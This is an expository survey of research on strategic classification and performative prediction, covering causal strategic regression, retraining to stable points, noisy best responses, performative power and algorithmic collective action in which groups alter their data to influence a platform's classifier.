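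To replace one unit of studying without losing marks, the student would need 2/3 of a unit of cheating and 2/3 of a unit of copying, which is more effort in total. If studying added only 1 to each score, the replacement would take just 2/3 of a unit in total, and no sensible grading scheme could get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such substitution is the only obstacle. They also prove that if some rule that rewards higher features can produce a given mix of effort, a weighted sum of the features can too.

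### Learning causes from people's responses

A designer who lacks this causal knowledge can get it by publishing rules and observing the results. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) say that this approach circumvents the "hardness result" of Miller and colleagues. The approach is consistent with the theorem because each published rule is an intervention that provides data the good incentives problem leaves out.

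Their method for improving outcomes takes d + 1 rounds, where d is the number of features the decision-maker can see. In the first round, the decision-maker rewards no features and records the average outcome. Each later round rewards one feature alone, and the change in the average outcome from the first round determines that feature's weight in the final rule. The rounds can run at the same time on separate groups of people.

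Shavit and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only the licence and defensive driving directly reduce accidents. People who buy a new car drive more defensively to protect it, which improves their outcome by 2. Learning to ride a motorcycle improves the outcome by 1 because people know the road better, but worsens it by 2 because they become more reckless. Minivan drivers tend to be careful, but buying a minivan doesn't change the outcome. After four rounds, the method would give car ownership, minivan driving and the licence weights in the ratio 2 : 0 : −1. It would reward car ownership because it leads to defensive driving, and penalise the licence because the added recklessness outweighs its direct benefit.

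That rule would be a poor predictor, since existing car owners are no safer than before. So encouraging good outcomes, predicting accurately and estimating the true causal effects can require three different rules. The method also assumes linear effects and new people in every round, and it makes decisions less accurate during testing. Shavit and colleagues recommend it mainly where outcomes appear quickly, as with short-term creditworthiness.

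A bank may reject deliberate tests because they would mean ignoring most of a customer's data. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) shows that ordinary retraining can be enough to tell gaming from improvement. Suppose a university finds that both school grades and the make of the parents' car predict success. If it gives weight to cars, families rent expensive ones for the visit day, the correlation weakens, and the next regression gives cars less weight. Grades keep their weight because students respond to it by studying more, which also helps them do better at university.

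The process can get stuck because the university only learns about features that people change. In one example, the true weights of two features are 1 and 2, but the first rule favours the first feature, so everyone changes that one. A standard regression that breaks ties in favour of small weights then estimates the weights as 1 and 0, and nobody ever changes the second feature, which is more valuable. Bechavod and colleagues fix this with a tie-breaking rule that puts a large weight on untested directions, and prove that the estimates then approach the true weights.

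The result also depends on people making real changes. A student who cheats on an exam raises the score without learning anything, and the regression would then underestimate how much exam scores matter. This requirement excludes much of what people usually mean by gaming.

*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) uses changes in the assessment rule as an instrument, a variable that shifts people's features but affects their outcomes only through those features. According to the paper, this would not work in the model of Shavit and colleagues, where a reward for owning a car also changes how people drive.

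### Who decides what counts as gaming

Later work models people more realistically. In the practice example above, the applicant ignores that practice would itself raise her contributions by improving her skill. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who may not fully understand the classifier or the causal graph, and who invest enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability.

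*Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) also allows a change in one feature to affect others, and it lets an outside stakeholder, such as a regulator, decide which changes are desirable. The decision-maker then limits how much the incentives for desirable effort may differ between two groups. In tests on census data, this limit reduced accuracy most when the groups already differed in the features the stakeholder wanted people to improve.

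Their example of a video platform shows why desirability needs a separate judgement. A clickbait title may really make more people want to click, so if the platform predicts clicks, the new title counts as an improvement under I(f), even though the platform may not want to be full of clickbait.

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023) object that Miller and colleagues' distinction keeps the moral scrutiny on the people being judged and takes the evaluator's target for granted. They describe law schools that offer golf lessons because elite firms do much of their socialising on golf courses. A firm may value golf because it is a sign of a privileged background. Laufer and colleagues argue that a capable student from a poorer family may be justified in taking lessons to get through the interview, because she is resisting an unfair criterion.

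Miller and colleagues had conceded part of this point. They wrote that the two labels often carry a moral judgement, usually from the system operator's point of view, and cited research arguing that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise control over a rule. The formula for I(f) still helps predict how a rule will affect a chosen outcome, but it can't show that the outcome was the right one to choose. If Y is legal skill, the golf lessons leave it unchanged and count as gaming, even though they lead the firm to hire a good lawyer it would otherwise have rejected.

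## From strategic responses to predictions that change their targets

The models described so far all assume people change their features when the gain is worth the cost. But a prediction can also alter what it predicts without anyone trying to game it. If a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, the larger payments make default more likely. If a navigation service reports a clear road, drivers switch to it and fill it up. Performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data or outcomes it predicts, covers all of these cases.

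The framework comes from *Performative Prediction* (2021), which Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt first released in 2020, when all four were at Berkeley.

### Replacing the cost function with a distribution map

In place of a model of individual costs, the four researchers use a distribution map, the function D(θ) giving the population data that result from deploying the model with parameters θ. The data include both features and outcomes. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. Here each model has its own data, and its average loss on those data is its performative risk:

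PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Z is a person's features and outcome, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. Minimising PR(θ) is hard because θ affects both the loss and the data, and the decision-maker usually sees D(θ) only after deploying θ.

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss of all models when each model is evaluated on the data its own deployment produces. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of all models on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

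The map depends only on the current model, so deploying the same model always produces the same data distribution. It cannot describe the applicants in Shao and colleagues' model, who respond to an average of past rules.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the outcome is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The forecaster predicts a probability of ½ + θX and tries to minimize squared error. The coin's own bias is μ, and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome.

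Suppose μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. Training on data collected before any forecast gives θ = 0.2, a forecast of 70% when X = 1. Publishing that forecast raises the true probability to 72%, so retraining gives θ = 0.22, which raises the probability to 72.2%. Repeated retraining converges to θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.222. The performative optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25.

| Model | θ | Forecast when X = 1 | True probability after the forecast | Performative risk |
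|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.2 | 70% | 72% | 0.2020 |
| Performatively stable | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

Only the stable forecast matches the probability that results from making it. The optimal forecast is more extreme than the resulting probability, but this makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, and that gain outweighs the error in the forecast.

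### When retraining settles down

Organisations commonly retrain a model when its data drift. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this leads to a unique stable point under three conditions:

- The distribution map is ε-sensitive, meaning that the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between populations is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one has to move the data points to turn one population into the other.
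- The loss is β-smooth, so its gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in the model or the data.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex, so it curves upward by at least γ in every direction.

Retraining then converges if ε < γ/β. If two models are one unit apart, their data differ by at most ε, and the best models for those two data sets differ by at most εβ/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, and the distance shrinks to zero if this factor is below 1. In the coin example, each round cuts the remaining distance to a tenth.

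If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever, and no stable forecast exists.

When the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too fast with the data, every stable point also lies within a distance proportional to ε of every optimum. Finding an optimum is harder than finding a stable point. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that a firm can check stability by retraining on its current data, but to check optimality it must know how every other model would do on the data that model would produce.

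### Strategic classification as a special case

Strategic classification fits this framework when D(θ) is the original population with each person's features x replaced by their best response to the classifier and their outcome y unchanged. The performative optimum is then the Stackelberg equilibrium of the 2016 model. Stable points are closely related to the Nash equilibria that Milli and colleagues argued for.

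The 2016 algorithm computes the optimum from a known cost function. Perdomo and colleagues gave the first conditions under which a firm can cope with gaming just by retraining, without knowing anyone's costs. However, their theorem requires a smooth and strongly convex loss, so it doesn't apply to the 2016 game. That game scores a classifier by its accuracy, measured by 0–1 loss, which jumps when a decision flips from right to wrong.

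The framework is also broader than strategic classification, in which only features change. A distribution map lets outcomes change too, as when a high interest rate causes a default or a student learns by preparing for a test. Comparing average outcomes before and after deployment even gives Miller and colleagues' measure of improvement. But the map isn't enough to calculate social burden, because D(θ) describes the population after it has responded, not the money or effort people spent responding.

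Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring data set. Simulated borrowers could manipulate 3 of the 10 features: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. They changed these features to lower their predicted risk of default, subject to a penalty that grew with the square of the change. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large.

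In this experiment, the theorem covers only very mild gaming. The ratio γ/β is at most about 0.027, so a feature with a coefficient of 1 could shift by less than 3% of its standard deviation. Of the tested values, only ε = 0.01 met the condition. A variant that updates the model one small step at a time also converged for small ε, even though no tested value met its condition, so convergence seems to be more common than the theory guarantees. But the simulated borrowers were unusually easy to handle because they cared about their score rather than a cutoff, so they all shifted by the same amount and never bunched at a threshold.

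### Three criticisms of perfect best response

When a classifier uses a cutoff, the assumption that people best-respond perfectly leads to awkward populations. Jagadeesan and colleagues made three criticisms of this assumption in 2021, using the terms of performative prediction.

Their first argument was that it doesn't match what people do. Besides the FICO scores, which have no empty stretch below the common cutoff, they cited restaurant ratings on Yelp. These show no significant jump where the site rounds up to the next half star, even though stars bring in customers and restaurants can post fake reviews. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the cutoffs while teachers could nudge their students' marks, but the jumps disappeared after grading reforms in 2012. The teachers had perfect control over the scores, which students don't have. In a field experiment in Kenya by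 Daniel Björkegren and colleagues, participants who saw the exact weights of a decision rule tended to change their behavior in the right direction, but their responses varied widely.

The second criticism is that stability is fragile. Stable thresholds exist if everyone best-responds, but not if a random fraction of people, however small, never responds. Those people fill the otherwise empty range below the cutoff, where applicants are then more likely than not to be qualified. The institution lowers the cutoff to admit them. Unqualified people then move up to the lower cutoff and the institution has to raise it again, so retraining alternates between two thresholds.

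The third criticism is that the optimal rule imposes a high social burden, because perfect best response leads to the strictest optimal threshold of all models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and nobody loses acceptance when the threshold falls.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose an alternative, the noisy response model, in which each person best-responds to the classifier's parameters plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Some people overshoot the cutoff and others fall short, which smooths out the crowd at the cutoff and the gap below it. Thresholds that are at least locally stable then exist even when some people never respond, and the optimal threshold imposes less burden. An institution could estimate σ by asking people what they believe the rule is, without testing classifiers on them. The paper supports the model with proofs and simulations but does not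 fit it to real responses.

Smooth responses also matter for newer guarantees. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study methods that output a set of possible outcomes guaranteed to contain the true one with, for example, 90% probability. They measure sensitivity, L, by the largest change in the probability of any event. If L is 1 or more, no method can meet this guarantee at the stable point in every such environment without sometimes returning a useless set that contains every outcome. If L is below 1, the data needed grows like 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 times the usual amount at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9.

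Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that L is large when manipulation is easy. But under perfect best response to a cutoff, even a tiny change in the cutoff moves everyone positioned at it, so no finite L is large enough. In the noisy response model, L is at most 1/(2σ).

### Did performative prediction grow out of strategic classification?

Good evidence links performative prediction directly to strategic classification. Perdomo and colleagues cite all three of Hardt's earlier papers on gaming, use strategic classification as their case study, and write that their framework "strictly subsumes" it. Kehrenberg and colleagues still use the family that buys books as an example of performative prediction. They add that the field goes beyond Goodhart's law, since a traffic forecast can change the traffic without anyone manipulating a measure.

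Performative prediction includes strategic classification but need not have grown out of it. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey published in *Statistical Science* in 2025, traces the idea to earlier work on economic forecasts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it forecast and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and R gives the outcome that each forecast causes. If R is continuous, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes, because the graph of R must meet the diagonal. Simon applied the argument to election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

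A performatively stable model is the machine-learning counterpart of that point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note several differences from the economic setting. For example, both features and outcomes can respond to predictions, and a model makes many individual predictions rather than one forecast for the whole economy. They present strategic classification as only one way to model the distribution map.

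The 2020 paper cites none of these four economists, so the survey is better evidence of who had the idea first than of what influenced the paper. The paper does cite later sociological work on performativity, research on data that drift over time, and *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, a 2018 paper that Hardt co-wrote on how lending decisions affect borrowers later, for example by leaving those who default worse off. Borrowers in that model don't try to game the lending decisions. Strategic classification was therefore one of several sources, and it supplied the special case worked out in the most detail.

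Models of individual behaviour also remain useful in practice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2024 result by Lin and Zrnic, who showed that when data are scarce, a somewhat wrong model of people's responses can lead to a better rule than a method that assumes almost nothing about those responses.

### Learning, steering and power

In Tübingen, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner drew out a consequence of the gap between stability and optimality. A firm can lower its performative risk by learning, which means fitting current data better, or by steering, which means moving the population to where prediction is easier. If φ is the current model and θ a new one, then

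PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))],

where Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of θ on data D. The first term measures learning and the bracket measures steering. In the coin example, switching from 0.222 to 0.25 raises the loss on current data from 0.2006 to 0.2014, but the coin then shifts and the loss falls to 0.2000. A forecaster who looked only at current data would never switch.

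Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how much a forecaster can lose by not steering outcomes. He proves that when predictions affect outcomes but not features, a forecaster can always efficiently find calibrated predictions, meaning that events with a forecast of 70% happen about 70% of the time. The result needs no smoothness condition, so it covers cases where a school gives extra help only to students whose predicted chances fall below a cutoff.

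Such predictions can still be as inaccurate as possible. In Perdomo's example, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A forecaster who randomly picks either 0.5 or a number very slightly above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but has a squared error of about 0.25, the highest of any forecast. A forecast of 0 or 1 has an error of only 0.01, because it makes the event's probability 0.01 or 0.99. Since these two forecasts are equally accurate, accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, even if the event is a student dropping out of school.

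*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change in participants' data that the firm could cause through any action in a given set, such as changes to a ranking algorithm. In a model based on strategic classification, a monopoly has the most performative power, because people will spend up to the full value of the service to satisfy its rule. Outside options reduce that power, and two firms with interchangeable services have none.

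Because the definition takes the largest effect of any action, measuring one action gives a lower bound. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did this for online search in 2024, with a randomised experiment that used a browser extension to rearrange results. They found that consistently ranking the top result lower could reduce its traffic by as much as 66%. They then used this measurement in a thought experiment about a shopping site that competes with Google's own service. If 80% of the site's search referrals come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two results, and the effect is a fifth smaller than at the top position, Google could influence about 30% of the traffic. This estimate depends on the assumed shares.

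### When people respond together

When many people respond to a model, their combined responses can also leave them worse off. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study the advice given to rejected applicants on how to get accepted. A company might tell applicants for a software job to earn a master's degree or to be more active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If many of them inflate their activity with automated tools, the retrained model gives activity less weight and may reject the people who followed the advice. A degree that teaches real skills should keep its value. König and colleagues therefore recommend advising people only to change causes of the outcome, which brings Miller and colleagues' distinction between gaming and improvement into performative prediction.

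A group that coordinates can use the same feedback to its advantage. In 2023 Hardt and co-authors modelled algorithmic collective action, in which a fraction α of the population agrees to change its data before a firm trains its classifier. The members add a signal to their features, such as a hidden watermark in a video, and pair it with the label they want. The classifier learns the association. Afterwards, the probability that adding the signal produces the desired label is at least

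1 − ((1 − α)/α)·ξ,

where ξ is how often the signal occurs naturally. If 1% of people take part and the signal occurs in one case in a thousand, the strategy works at least 90% of the time. This version of the theorem assumes a firm that learns the best possible classifier from its data, but weaker versions hold without that.

In the 2016 game, people respond individually to a finished rule, and the designer tries to cancel out their responses. Here they act together to influence the rule itself, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat this as a legitimate way to contest a platform's decisions. Researchers have studied such strategies as ways to get underrepresented musicians more exposure on streaming services and to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms. The gain depends on the platform's influence. If being promoted adds β to a member's revenue, and the signal doesn't otherwise affect revenue,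 the collective gains at least β times its probability of success. The theorem also applies to a ring of spammers, so whether a collective is legitimate depends on its aims and whom it harms.

Organising a collective is also harder than the formula suggests. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists free-riding among the challenges that later studies have found. Collectives can also interfere with each other. In experiments on language classification and recommendation, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) reports cases where a collective's effectiveness fell from nearly 100% alone to nearly 25% when a second one was active. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds that each collective can compute with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and strategies.
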